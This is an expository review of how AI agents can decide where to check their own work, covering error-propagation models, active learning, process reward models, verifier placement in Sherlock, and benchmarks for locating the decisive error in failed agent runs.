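In a long chain, the share of corrupted work levels off at g/(g + ρ − gρ), where g is the chance that a step introduces an error and ρ is the chance that a check catches an inherited one. If g is 10% and there are no checks, 41% of the work is corrupted after five steps, 93% after 25, and in the long run all of it. A check that catches 20% of inherited errors lowers the long-run share to about 36%, and one that catches 60% lowers it to about 16%. Even a perfect check can't lower it below 10%, because in this model a check catches only errors in a step's input, not those the step itself makes.

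Let μ be the chance that the input is corrupted and λ the loss from a corrupted output. Moving from a weaker check to a stronger one pays if

extra cost ≤ λ × (1 − g) × μ × (increase in the catch rate).

This is the formula for a single check, applied to the difference between two checks and leaving out false alarms. The factor 1 − g is included because catching an inherited error gains nothing if the step then makes a new one. Suppose a stronger check would catch 90% of errors instead of 60%, and g is 5%. For the refund agent's interpretation, with an error chance of 10% and a loss of $5,000, the stronger check is worth up to $142.50 more than the weaker one. For the matching, with an error chance of 20% and a loss of $50, it is worth up to $2.85 more. If the upgrade costs $5, the agent should buy it for the interpretation and use the cheaper check for the matching.

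Anand and Singh warn that the rule treats the chance of a corrupted input as fixed. If the same checking policy applies at every step of a chain, better checks make later inputs less likely to be corrupted, which lowers the value of checking them. A designer choosing one policy for the whole chain should compare policies by their total costs once the error rates have stabilized.

The model also covers checks that stop working. In its example, the check that uses the fewest resources is a test that depends on a shared tool, which sometimes degrades without notice. The agent estimates the tool's condition from a noisy signal, such as an unexpected mismatch. If the tool's condition doesn't affect how often the steps themselves fail, the best policy is to use this test, if at all, only until the probability of degradation passes a threshold, and then switch permanently to whichever option is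 best when the tool is broken. In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 35%, after which the agent switched to the check that used the most resources. If the checks' resource requirements are different, the best choice after the threshold can be no check at all.

Learning whether the tool works also has value, but only if it changes which check is best. In the simulations, a policy that responded to the signal left 13.7% of the work corrupted, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mix of checks at equal spending. Responding to the signal gained nothing when the signal carried no information or when the cheap test remained the best choice even after it degraded.

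Anand and Singh tested the policy only in simulations with costs and error rates they had chosen, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real agents. They also leave out reviewers that introduce new errors and checks that miss the same errors as the model being checked. The rule for upgrading a check seems more useful than the exact thresholds, because an operator can try to estimate its inputs.

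### Checks that are useful only together

So far, each check's value has been independent of the other checks. Anand and Singh prove that an agent can choose checks one at a time without losing anything if no check affects later errors or later observations. They point out that the condition is narrow. It fails whenever one check changes the value of another.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the export dropped some rows, and that this would cost $50. For $0.20 each, the agent can look up how many payments the payment processor recorded in March and count the rows in its export. Neither number is useful alone, because the agent doesn't know what it should be. Each check by itself is therefore worth −$0.20, and an agent that values checks one at a time will make neither. But the agent could detect missing rows by comparing the two numbers, so the pair is worth 0.02 × $50 − $0.40 = $0.60.

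The opposite mistake is to count the same benefit twice. Two reviewers that notice exactly the same misreadings may each be worth $139, but once the agent has used one, the other adds only cost. An agent that ranked its checks once and bought the top two could end up with both. It can avoid this by recalculating the values after every result. One line of research in Ünlüyurt's review relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a check is never worth more after other checks than before them. Under that condition, repeatedly choosing the check with the best return for its cost guarantees a limit on how far the total cost can be from the optimum.

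Recalculating doesn't help with the row counts, because the agent never makes the first look-up. It has to value the pair together. The same problem arises when one check unlocks another. Suppose that opening an archive costs $1 and reveals no faults, but allows a second $1 check that finds a fault 30% of the time. A separate $1 check finds a fault 10% of the time. If the agent ranks the checks individually, opening the archive comes last. Together, the two archive checks have a 30% chance of finding a fault for $2, or 15% per dollar, and doing them first lowers the expected cost of the whole sequence from $2.80 to $2.70.

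Valuing every combination of checks quickly becomes impractical. A 200-step plan with one possible check per step has 19,900 pairs of checks and over 1.3 million groups of three. But an agent can value only the combinations with an obvious connection, such as two records of the same quantity, or a file and the checks that need it.

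## What active learning found about querying uncertain cases

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar choice for decades. To train a program to sort documents or payments into categories, people have to label examples by hand, which takes time or money. In active learning, the program being trained (the learner) chooses which examples a person should label, to reach high accuracy with few labels. The simplest strategy is to choose the examples the learner is least certain of, just as the agent checks the least certain step of its plan.

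Settles (2010) uses a toy problem in *Active Learning Literature Survey* to show why querying uncertain cases can work so well. In refund terms, suppose the shop wants to learn how close together two identical payments must be to count as a double charge. It has 1,000 past pairs, sorted by the time between the payments. The double charges are exactly the pairs below some unknown cut-off. The learner is least certain about the pair in the middle. If a person labels that pair a double charge, all the pairs with shorter gaps must be double charges too, so one label settles half the cases. Ten labels chosen this way are enough to find the cut-off, while ten random labels would leave about 180 pairs unsettled on average.

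### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named the strategy of querying uncertain cases uncertainty sampling and tested it on newswire headlines. The learner had to recognize ten topics, each covering fewer than one headline in 200. For each topic, it started with three matching headlines, then selected four more at a time for labeling, choosing those with an estimated probability of matching close to 50%. With 999 labels, it did better on six of the ten topics than a learner trained on all 319,463 headlines. In some cases, random selection needed 500 times as many labels to do equally well.

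The 500-fold saving is a best case. If a topic covers one headline in 1,000, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no headlines on that topic, so random selection was bound to do badly. Lewis and Gale also point out that a small sample shouldn't beat the full set, and suspect that their training method made poor use of large amounts of data.

With only two possible labels, the least certain case is the one closest to 50%. With three or more, there are several ways to define it. Least confidence picks the case whose most likely label has the lowest probability. Margin picks the case with the smallest gap between the two most likely labels. Entropy picks the case whose probability is most spread out over all the labels. These can disagree, as in this invented example with three pairs of payments:

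| Pair | Double charge | Early renewal | Separate orders | Highest probability | Gap between top two | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 49% | 1% | 50% | 1 point | 1.07 |
| B | 44% | 40% | 16% | 44% | 4 points | 1.47 |
| C | 48% | 26% | 26% | 48% | 22 points | 1.52 |

Margin picks A, least confidence picks B and entropy picks C. Least confidence is closest to the agent's rule, because one minus the highest probability is the learner's estimate of its chance of being wrong. Settles reports mixed results from comparisons of the three, so the best choice may depend on the task.

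### Outliers, noise and confident mistakes

A label is useful to the learner only if it helps it with other cases. Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, object that uncertainty sampling often picks outliers. Suppose one of the shop's customers splits each payment across three currencies. The learner may be very uncertain about that customer's payments, but labeling them won't help it with anyone else's.

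Labels also can't remove every kind of uncertainty. Suppose half the customers who buy the same gift card twice within a minute meant to, and nothing in the data shows which half. The learner is then correct to give each pair a 50% chance of being intentional. That estimate will stay at 50% however many pairs a person labels, so uncertainty sampling will keep selecting them for labeling.

A learner can also assign high confidence to a wrong prediction and so never query that case. In an example from slides titled *active learning*, the cases fall into four groups that make up 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the total. The learner ends up with an error rate of 5%, although 2.5% is possible, and no number of further labels will reduce it.

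This can happen with the payment gaps. Suppose the pairs are sorted from shortest gap to longest. The first 45% are all double charges, and the next 5% are deliberate purchases of several gift cards. In the 5% after that, the half with shorter gaps are double charges and the other half aren't. None of the last 45% are double charges. The learner must use a single cut-off. Its first few random labels will probably come from the two large groups. If its first cut-off falls in the third group, it will then query only pairs near that cut-off, and their labels will only move the cut-off to the middle of the group. The learner never queries the gift card pairs because it classifies them as double charges with high confidence, even though moving the cut-off below them would halve its errors.

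Language models that learn from their own answers can fail in a similar way. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems by treating the most common of several sampled answers as correct. The models improved at first, but then got much worse. Before the collapse, the most common answers became less and less accurate, and training on them reinforced the errors. When the researchers left out the problems where the most common answer was wrong, performance stayed stable.

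### Better ways to choose

Query by committee is one response to the overconfidence of a single model. The learner trains several models on the same labels and requests a label for the case on which they disagree most. Settles reports that even two or three models can work well. In the gift-card example, one model might put its cut-off below the gift cards and another above them, so the learner would ask about the gift cards. But the method can miss a mistake that all the models share, because they don't disagree about it.

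To avoid outliers, the learner can multiply each case's uncertainty by its average similarity to the other cases, a method called density weighting. The payments in three currencies would then score low because no other cases resemble them.

Noise needs a different correction. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposes choosing the case whose label would reveal the most about the learner's parameters. For a case x with unknown label y, parameters θ and existing labels D, this mutual information is

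I(θ; y | x, D) = H(y | x, D) − E[H(y | x, θ)].

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the right parameters, and no label can remove that part. Suppose every plausible model gives the gift-card purchases a 50% chance of being double charges. The total and the remainder are both 1 bit, so a label would provide no information about the parameters. For another pair, half the models give a 99% chance and half give 1%. The total is again 1 bit, but only 0.08 bits would remain, so a label would be expected to provide 0.92 bits. Uncertainty sampling would treat the two pairs as equal because it considers only the total.

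Roy and McCallum propose expected error reduction, which selects the case whose label should most improve the learner's predictions. For each candidate, the learner tries each possible label, retrains with it, and estimates its remaining error on the other unlabeled cases. It averages these estimates, weighted by its predicted probability of each label, and queries the candidate with the lowest average. Suppose the learner has a 50% chance of being wrong about one odd payment, and a 30% chance of being wrong about each of 41 payments that all have the same answer. Labeling the odd payment removes 0.5 expected errors, while labeling one of the 41 removes 12.3 because it settles all 41.

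Roy and McCallum tested their method on sorting messages from two online discussion groups about computer graphics and window systems. It reached 77% accuracy after 16 labels, while a density-weighted committee needed 68. On a harder pair of groups, the advantage shrank to 42 labels against 70. The method takes a lot of computation because it retrains the learner for every candidate and every possible label. It also relies on the learner's own probabilities, so a learner that is confidently wrong will misjudge how useful a label would be. The method succeeded when it minimized the remaining entropy, but when it minimized the expected number of mistakes, it did no better than random selection, and Roy and McCallum couldn't explain why.

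Wang and colleagues also choose labels by their effect. Their training method compares each of a model's answers with the average for the same problem, then makes the better ones more likely. They measure how much this comparison would change if the true answer replaced the most common one. If five of eight sampled answers agree on a wrong answer and the other three are right, their formula gives a change of 5.7. If the other three are also wrong, the change is 2.8, because the model has no right answer to learn from.

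Choosing labels by this measure worked better than choosing them at random or by the distribution of the model's answers, both of which still ended in collapse. The measure requires the true answer, so a practical version has to predict it. With true answers for 20% of the problems, that version consistently beat a method that used no true answers.

Active learning doesn't always beat random selection. Settles cites a study of logistic regression in which active learning sometimes needed more labels than random selection, and another in which standard strategies often did much worse than random selection when they chose examples in batches. Most published results are favorable, but Settles notes that researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

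### Training models that judge steps

Active learning connects more directly to agents through process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and can serve as checks. Labeling every step by hand is slow, so it matters which solutions people label.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps of mathematical solutions, usually stopping at the first bad one. They chose solutions that their current best model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so apart from the occasional grading mistake, the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. They did this in ten rounds, retraining the model after each one, and kept about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

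Unlike uncertainty sampling, this method looks for confident mistakes. It could do so because the problems had known answers. A working agent usually doesn't know the right result, but a failed test can similarly show it that something is wrong in a plan whose steps all looked fine.

Lightman and colleagues estimated that labeling solutions chosen by their method was about 2.6 times as efficient as labeling solutions at random. The estimate comes from a simulation in which a large reward model, instead of people, labeled solutions to train smaller reward models. Of the chosen solutions, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Retraining the selecting model made the process unstable and brought no improvement, so the estimate excludes retraining and doesn't measure the ten rounds of the real project.

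Later work removed the need for known answers. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the reward model has many output layers, each making its own prediction about a step. The method selects a solution for labeling if the model's average confidence in any step is below 95%, or if the predictions for any step differ by more than a small threshold. It considers only the steps up to the first one the model predicts is wrong. A stronger reasoning model, rather than a person, then labels the selected solutions.

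On 100,000 solutions, using both low confidence and disagreement to choose what to label matched the result of labeling everything, with half as many labels. Random selection with the same number of labels did 3.3% worse. Using either signal alone also did worse than using both, which suggests that a single model's confidence misses some useful cases. The thresholds came from a search over several settings, but most of the other settings also beat random selection.

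In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) returned to human experts for labels. They had a model condense each long solution into its essential steps, then ran their verifier several times on each one to find the first error. If three of eight attempts pointed to step 4, three to step 7 and two found no error, the consistency score would be 3/8. The experts labeled the solutions with the lowest scores, plus a few with high scores in case the verifier was consistently wrong. After more than 40,000 expert labels, the verifier scored 83.1 at detecting flawed solutions, compared with 75.5 for the model it started from. That gain reflects the labels and training as well as the selection, so it doesn't show how much the selection contributed.

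The same idea can help people review records of whole tasks. In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into records of simulated household tasks and had people check whether each fault was labeled correctly. An active learner showed them the most uncertain records first.

### Labels and checks

Active learning can reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but this is only weak evidence that an agent should check its least certain step, because a label improves the learner's predictions on many later cases, while a check usually corrects one plan.

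Active learning and checking an agent's plan both involve a limited budget and a model that has to judge its own uncertainty, so they have a lot in common. An agent can waste checks on doubts that no check will resolve, just as a learner can waste labels on noise, and both can overlook mistakes they are confident about. The remedies that don't depend on learning also apply to agents. An agent can compare several models instead of trusting one, and it can check a few confident steps, just as Wu and colleagues label a few confident cases.

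But an agent should check uncertain outliers that a learner should skip. If the customer who pays in three currencies is due a $5,000 refund and the agent is only 50% sure of it, the agent should check that refund, even though the result reveals nothing about other customers. A learner would do better to get a label for a typical payment.

Labels and checks also differ in value when a model is completely confident and wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer all eight times in Wang and colleagues' method, their formula assigns zero value to learning the true answer. The model has no better answer to reinforce, so the label wouldn't change its training. But if an agent is about to act on that answer, a check could prevent the whole loss.

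Active classification, as Settles describes it, is a closer match for an agent's check. A trained model can request missing facts about the current case, as when a diagnostic program requests another test for a patient. It aims to keep the combined cost of tests and wrong diagnoses low, and it need not learn anything for the next patient. This is a value-of-information problem, like the agent's.

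The comparison with labels works better when one decision affects many cases. If the refund agent matches payments with a single rule, checking one typical pair also tests the rule on all the similar pairs in the list. The agent should then choose a typical pair over an odd one, for the same reason a learner should.

It also works better if the agent keeps what it learns. Suppose the shop runs the refund job every month and the agent saves the manager's explanation of "charged twice". With the earlier figures, a 10% chance of a $5,000 misreading is an expected loss of $500 in one run. If the agent would repeat that misreading unnoticed for a year, the expected loss is $6,000, and one question could prevent it. Correcting a single false match only helps with that month's run.

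## Which errors decide the outcome of a run

The refund arithmetic assumed that no later step could correct an earlier failure. In practice, agents repair many of their own mistakes, so a step that often goes wrong may do little harm. Suppose the refund agent matches payments wrongly in 20% of runs, but catches and corrects three-quarters of these errors when it computes the amounts, because some refunds come out larger than the original payment. Matching errors then ruin only 5% of runs. If the agent misreads the instruction in 10% of runs and nothing later in the plan can reveal the mistake, all of those runs are ruined. A check is therefore more useful on the interpretation, although matching is still the step most likely to go wrong.

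The expected loss from a step depends on how likely the step is to fail and how much damage an error there does. The earlier examples used made-up values for the damage. Researchers have measured it by corrupting a step on purpose and seeing what happens to the result, or by collecting failed runs and looking for the mistake responsible.

Agents repair mistakes even in runs that fail. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three annotators mark the wrong steps in 50 failed runs from two older benchmarks. The annotators found 381 wrong steps out of 1,373, or more than seven per run. Earlier annotators had blamed one mistake in each run for the failure, which left 331 others. The agents later repaired 62% of these. Another 7% never affected anything, as when an agent counted four search results as two but never used the number. The remaining 31% influenced later steps. These shares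 are rough, because the annotators agreed only moderately on which steps were wrong and less on what became of them. Even an agent that checked only wrong steps, chosen at random, would find the one blamed for the failure in about one check out of eight.

### Corrupting a step on purpose

Ro and colleagues had measured how expensive verifiers can be and wanted to know where to put them. Their system, Sherlock, works on tasks that a planning model has divided into a graph of subtasks, where each subtask receives the outputs of those it depends on.

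To find out how much a subtask matters, they first run the whole workflow normally and record the result. Then they corrupt that subtask, rerun everything after it, and measure how much the accuracy of the final result falls. A subtask's vulnerability is the average fall over many faults:

vulnerability(n) = E[Δ],

where Δ is the loss of accuracy after one fault in subtask n. They turned off random sampling in the model, so that a change in the result would come from the fault and not from chance.

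They injected three kinds of fault. About 53% of the faults replaced a subtask's output with a faulty one, 29% altered its instructions, and 19% removed some or all of the context from earlier subtasks. They took the proportions from an earlier study of how often each kind of failure occurs when several agents work together.

Across more than 100 workflow graphs and 15,000 runs, faults in the final subtask did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later subtasks could often correct them. A middle subtask mattered more if it combined many inputs, but the number of later subtasks that used its output made almost no difference.

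The result for final subtasks is partly built into the method, because when a subtask's output is the workflow's answer, replacing it with a faulty output makes the answer wrong. Vulnerability also does not measure how often a subtask goes wrong by itself, because the experimenter supplies the fault.

Sherlock's placement rule uses only the position of each subtask. It puts the first verifier on the final subtask and the second on the first subtask. Any others go to the middle subtasks, starting with those that have the most inputs. With two verifiers for the refund plan, it would check the sending and the interpretation and skip the matching, which is the least certain step. With the same number of verifiers, this rule gave more accurate results than placing them at random or spacing them evenly. Ro and colleagues didn't compare it with placing verifiers on the least certain subtasks, so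 their tests don't show which of these two rules is better.

### Choosing a verifier and going back

Sherlock also chooses which verifier to attach to each selected subtask. It can have the model criticize and revise its own output, or have a larger model write the criticism. It can also take the majority of several answers, have a judge compare answers from two models, or let the models debate. A small model, trained on past results, reads the subtask's prompt and picks the verifier with the highest expected value of

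U = P − λC.

P is the gain in accuracy, C is the extra cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts.

Verifiers that used more compute weren't always better, and small differences in design could change accuracy a lot. On one set of tool-use tasks, the model was right 65.8% of the time without a verifier. When a judge model picked the sampled answer closest to the majority, accuracy rose to 71.4%. When the same judge wrote a new answer from the samples, accuracy fell to 39.7%. Ro and colleagues attribute this drop to the judge's training for evaluation, which had made it worse at following other instructions, such as the required format.

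To save time, Sherlock starts the next subtasks while the verifier is still working. If the verifier returns a substantially different output, the system discards everything that relied on the old one and reruns it. For instruction-following and tool-use tasks, it judges the difference by comparing the wording of the two outputs. Similar wording is weak evidence that two programs or calculations are equivalent, so for code and mathematics the system discards and reruns the dependent work without making this comparison.

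Working ahead is worthwhile because verifiers often leave an output unchanged. If a verifier has probability m of agreeing with the output, the expected waste is (1 − m) times the cost of the work done during the check. With 80% agreement and $5 of work, this is $1. The refund agent could work ahead while a reviewer checked its matches, but it would have to wait for the review to finish before sending any money.

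Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with no verification on three benchmarks covering instructions, mathematics and code. Its verification cost was 26% lower than that of a rival system that searches for a good workflow by trial and error. Working ahead reduced the average time to a fully verified result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark. The subtasks ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards. A stronger model might recover from more faults in the first subtask as well as the middle ones, so the ranking of positions may not hold for it.

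### Finding the decisive error in a failed run

Studying failed runs avoids artificial faults, but someone has to work out which mistake caused the failure. Qi and colleagues describe a run in which a customer with a $200 budget asked an airline's agent about moving to business class. Upgrading both flights would have cost $408. At step 25 of 49, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although its instructions required all flights in a reservation to share a cabin class. The agent then made repeated failed payment attempts before transferring the customer to a person.

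The decisive error, the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, is the offer at step 25. The failed payments are the most visible problem in the log, but they resulted from a plan that could never have worked. Correcting the agent's mistake at step 13, when it left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations, wouldn't have saved the run.

Researchers usually call an error decisive if the run would have succeeded with the earlier steps unchanged, that step corrected, and everything afterwards going right. Taken literally, this would include mistakes that the agent later repaired, because a run without them would also succeed under those conditions. Qi and colleagues therefore told annotators to ignore mistakes that the agent corrected or that never affected the outcome, and to choose the earliest of the rest.

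Other researchers label failed runs differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the error's origin, the earliest point where the state of the task went wrong in a way that led to the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows a run to have several contributing steps. Its annotators discussed unclear cases, such as those where either bad reasoning or an uninformative tool reply could be to blame, until they agreed.

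Qi and colleagues used their own guidelines to build TrajErrBench, a set of 486 failed runs. It has 400 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, averaging 29 steps, and 86 coding runs from SWE-bench Pro, averaging 120. Three annotators labeled each run, and at least two had to choose the same step. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding. The coding figure makes the task look easier than it was, because the researchers started with 110 coding runs and kept only the 86 on which two annotators agreed.

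The annotators also saw suggestions from three models before they chose. For customer service, Gemini 3.1 Pro's suggestion matched the final label 77% of the time. Some of the agreement between annotators may therefore come from reading the same suggestions.

Most decisive errors were errors in reasoning (61% in customer service and 57% in coding). The agent typically had the information it needed but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the coding runs, 41% of decisive errors came from choosing the wrong way to implement something. Errors in actions, such as a badly formed tool call, were much rarer, at 6% in customer service and 13% in coding. Decisive errors are therefore hard to catch with automatic checks, because a tool will usually carry out a valid command even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

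*Who&When Pro* avoids the disputes over labels by creating the failures. Its builders exactly replay the beginning of a successful run and then inject an error, so they know where the failure started. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. *AgenTracer* also labels runs automatically, by injecting faults into some and replaying others with changes.

### How accurately methods locate it

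*RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on several of these benchmarks. The paper's own method, ReCast, has a language model read a finished run and extracts the model's internal states at each step. A small trained network then uses those states to rank the steps. Who&When is an older benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, some designed by an algorithm and others by hand. TraceElephant and AFTraj-2K are similar collections. The table shows how often each method's first choice was the labeled step.

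| Benchmark | Always the first step | Random step | GPT-5.6 Luna, going step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, designed by algorithm | 16% | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, designed by hand | 2% | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 7% | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 7% | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | 0% | 11% | 54% | 84% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | 7% | 26% | 64% | 91% |

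ReCast did far better on the last two benchmarks, where it had trained on other runs from the same collection, than in the first four rows, where it had trained on separate data. Who&When Pro also seems to be an easier test. A random guess is right 26% of the time, so many of its runs must have only a few steps to choose from. An injected error may also differ from nearby steps in ways that a natural error wouldn't, and a network trained on thousands of injected errors could learn to recognize the injection. The 91% is therefore weak evidence that ReCast could find most natural errors.

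On TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues tested their own method, TrajDebug. It first collects mistakes it can support with two quotations, one from the faulty step and one from whatever that step contradicts. It then checks whether the agent resolved each mistake and whether the mistake affected the end of the run, before choosing the one responsible. TrajDebug located the decisive step in 53% of customer-service runs and 24% of coding runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a simple prompt, did about equally well on customer service but located the step in only 17% of coding runs.

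A list of mistakes isn't much help if most of them had no effect on the outcome. Tracking what became of each mistake was especially useful in the long coding runs, where removing that stage lowered TrajDebug's accuracy from 24% (21 runs) to 16% (14 runs).

Another difficulty is that the steps after an error often look worse than the error itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In their example, an agent clicks the wrong link, lands on an irrelevant page, and then makes failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately is likely to blame one of those attempts instead of the wrong click. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) runs this risk because it computes a reward for each step and blames the step with the lowest. An agent that checks its least certain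 step runs the same risk, because it may be most uncertain when dealing with the consequences of a mistake it made confidently much earlier.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues correct for this by passing some of the blame backward. If step i has an error score Sᵢ, its adjusted score is

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ.

Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly each one draws on step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The method estimates these weights from a language model's attention to step i as it reads the later steps. Suppose the wrong click has a score of 0.3, and the only later step is a failed recovery with a score of 0.6. With γ = 1, the click's score rises to 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, while the recovery stays at 0.6 because nothing follows it. With a model of 9 billion parameters, the method found the decisive step in 48% of runs on the algorithm-designed part of Who&When and 34%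 on the hand-designed part, which had only 29 test runs.

### What a fixed guess can achieve

A method can score well on some of these benchmarks without reading the runs. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (October 2026), Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On three sets of customer-service failures from τ-bench, the last step was the labeled step in 67%, 88% and 96% of runs. A method that picked the step with the most unusual internal state was right in 31%, 53% and 12% of the same runs.

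The last step matched the label so often because of how the runs are labeled. In most of these failures, the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a person, without doing anything that made the goal unreachable. Such a run has no decisive error in the strict sense, so the convention is to label the point where the agent gave up, which is almost always at the end.

Naagarajan and Streif also looked for decisive steps that they could verify. They replayed each run's changes to the database and searched for the earliest one after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, had such a step. On those failures, naming a fixed position did little better than guessing at random. The share with a verifiable step ranged from none for Mistral-24B on airline tasks to 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks in the newer τ²-bench.

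A reported accuracy therefore means little without the best fixed guess beside it. An accuracy of 60% would be excellent on Who&When but far worse than always naming the last step on the retail runs. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting the difference, which they call positional lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed position.

On the algorithm-designed part of Who&When, always naming the first step as the error is right 15.9% of the time. Published accuracies there range from 12.5% to 51.6%, or from about 3 percentage points below that baseline to 36 above it. The strongest published systems clearly get useful information from the text. But in Naagarajan and Streif's audit, only six of 30 comparisons showed a reliable improvement over the best fixed position, and all six involved solutions to mathematics problems. None of the methods they ran on agents' logs showed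 a reliable improvement.

Some low scores also come from a mismatch in definitions. Judge models tend to look for an early cause, while the label marks the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the labeling convention to one judge, its accuracy on a set of airline runs rose from 41% to 85%, still below the 88% achieved by always naming the last step.

These results don't support Sherlock's finding that errors in the final step matter most. Choosing the last step scores well on τ-bench because, by convention, the label goes on that step when an agent gives up. On the hand-designed part of Who&When, choosing the last step is correct only 12% of the time, and choosing the first step 2%. In TrajErrBench, decisive errors often fall in the middle or later part of the run, after the agent has gathered information.

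### Measuring where a run was lost

The labels in Who&When and TrajErrBench depend on somebody's reading of a log. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, instead restarted coding agents from points within their own failed runs. They restored the files to their state after a given step, gave the agent its log up to that point, and let it continue many times. The share of continuations that passed the project's tests estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The damage done by a step is the drop

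Δₜ = V(t − 1) − V(t).

In a failed run, the agent's chance of success falls from its starting value to zero, and several steps can contribute to that fall. If the agent started with a 60% chance and one step reduced it from 50% to 20%, that step accounts for half of the loss.

The main experiment covered 47 failed runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B, with an average of 331 continuations for each. In 17 runs, a single step caused at least half of the loss in the chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps, none of which caused most of the loss. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. It usually happened at an ordinary step, such as searching for a file, where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

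Shen and colleagues then had four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, name the first mistake in each run. The researchers tested 95 of the named steps and found no drop in the agent's chance of success at 64 of them. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator labeled some of the same runs, and the researchers also found no drop at 5 of the 10 labels they tested. The results were similar for a smaller agent, with no drop at 63% of the tested labels.

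Of the 162 steps that the four models named, 43 came too late, after the point where the researchers could be confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%, so it could not fall much further. Others came too early, at something that looked like a mistake but did not lower the agent's chance of success. The exact step with the largest drop is also hard to find. In simulations based on the measured curves, even the full restart procedure found it only 28% of the time. When many small errors contribute to a failure, the question of which step was decisive may have no good answer.

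### Why the measurements disagree

Fault injection measures how much damage an error does when it happens, while a collection of failed runs also reflects how often it happens. Suppose step A goes wrong in 10 of 1,000 runs and ruins 9 of them, while step B goes wrong in 200 runs and ruins 20. Fault injection would show that an error at A ruins the run 90% of the time, compared with 10% for an error at B. But B would account for more than twice as many failed runs as A. If a perfect check takes the same effort at either step, the agent should check B, because that saves 20 runs instead of 9.

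Step C might go wrong in 300 of every thousand runs but ruin only 3, which would make it the least certain of the three steps and the least useful to check. The number of ruined runs per thousand combines likelihood and damage, so an operator with enough logs could use it to choose which steps to check. But failed runs contain little evidence about rare errors, such as a payment sent to the wrong account, and an operator might have to inject those errors to learn their effects.

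Injected faults can also differ from natural ones. They may produce nonsense that is easy to detect in a later subtask, while an agent's real mistakes tend to be plausible. Sherlock may therefore underestimate the damage from errors in the middle of a workflow. Shen and colleagues' coding agent often doomed its run while reading files, well before the end. An early wrong diagnosis may have had the same effect there as a misread instruction in Sherlock's workflows, because every later step relied on it.

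Labels and restarts disagree because they rest on different assumptions about what follows the step. The usual definition of a decisive error assumes that the rest of the run goes right, while a restart lets the same agent continue with its usual weaknesses. Suppose an agent writes a faulty function, but notices and repairs such faults nearly every time. If that run fails, a reader may blame the function, even though writing it barely reduced the agent's chance of success. The restart measurement is more useful for placing checks on that agent, but it doesn't apply to an agent that is better or worse at repairs.

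### Hindsight and prediction

A decisive error found after a run has failed may not have been predictable during the run. The annotators for TrajErrBench knew that each run had failed and had details of the failure, such as which tests the code didn't pass. Many methods for locating errors also rely on later steps. ReCast reads the complete run, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use problems that follow a step as evidence that the step was wrong. An agent deciding whether to check a step has none of this information.

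Steps that look like obvious mistakes afterwards may also be common in successful runs. Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs with failed ones without telling the judges. Two of the judges, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, each found a "first mistake" in eight of the ten. The researchers estimated that restarting runs at the steps the four judges named would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because restarting would have discarded good work.

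The type of step doesn't help much either. In 81% of the failed runs, the step with the largest drop was one where the agent only read something. But 75% of all steps were of this type, so an agent that checked them all would be checking most of its run.

Agents might be able to catch some of these errors in time. In TrajErrBench, about 98% of the decisive errors contradicted either the task's instructions or something earlier in the run. The airline agent, for example, had the rule about cabin classes in its instructions before it made the offer, so a verifier that compared the two could have caught the mistake. However, annotators could mark an error only if they could cite evidence against it, which may have excluded mistakes that nobody could have recognized at the time.

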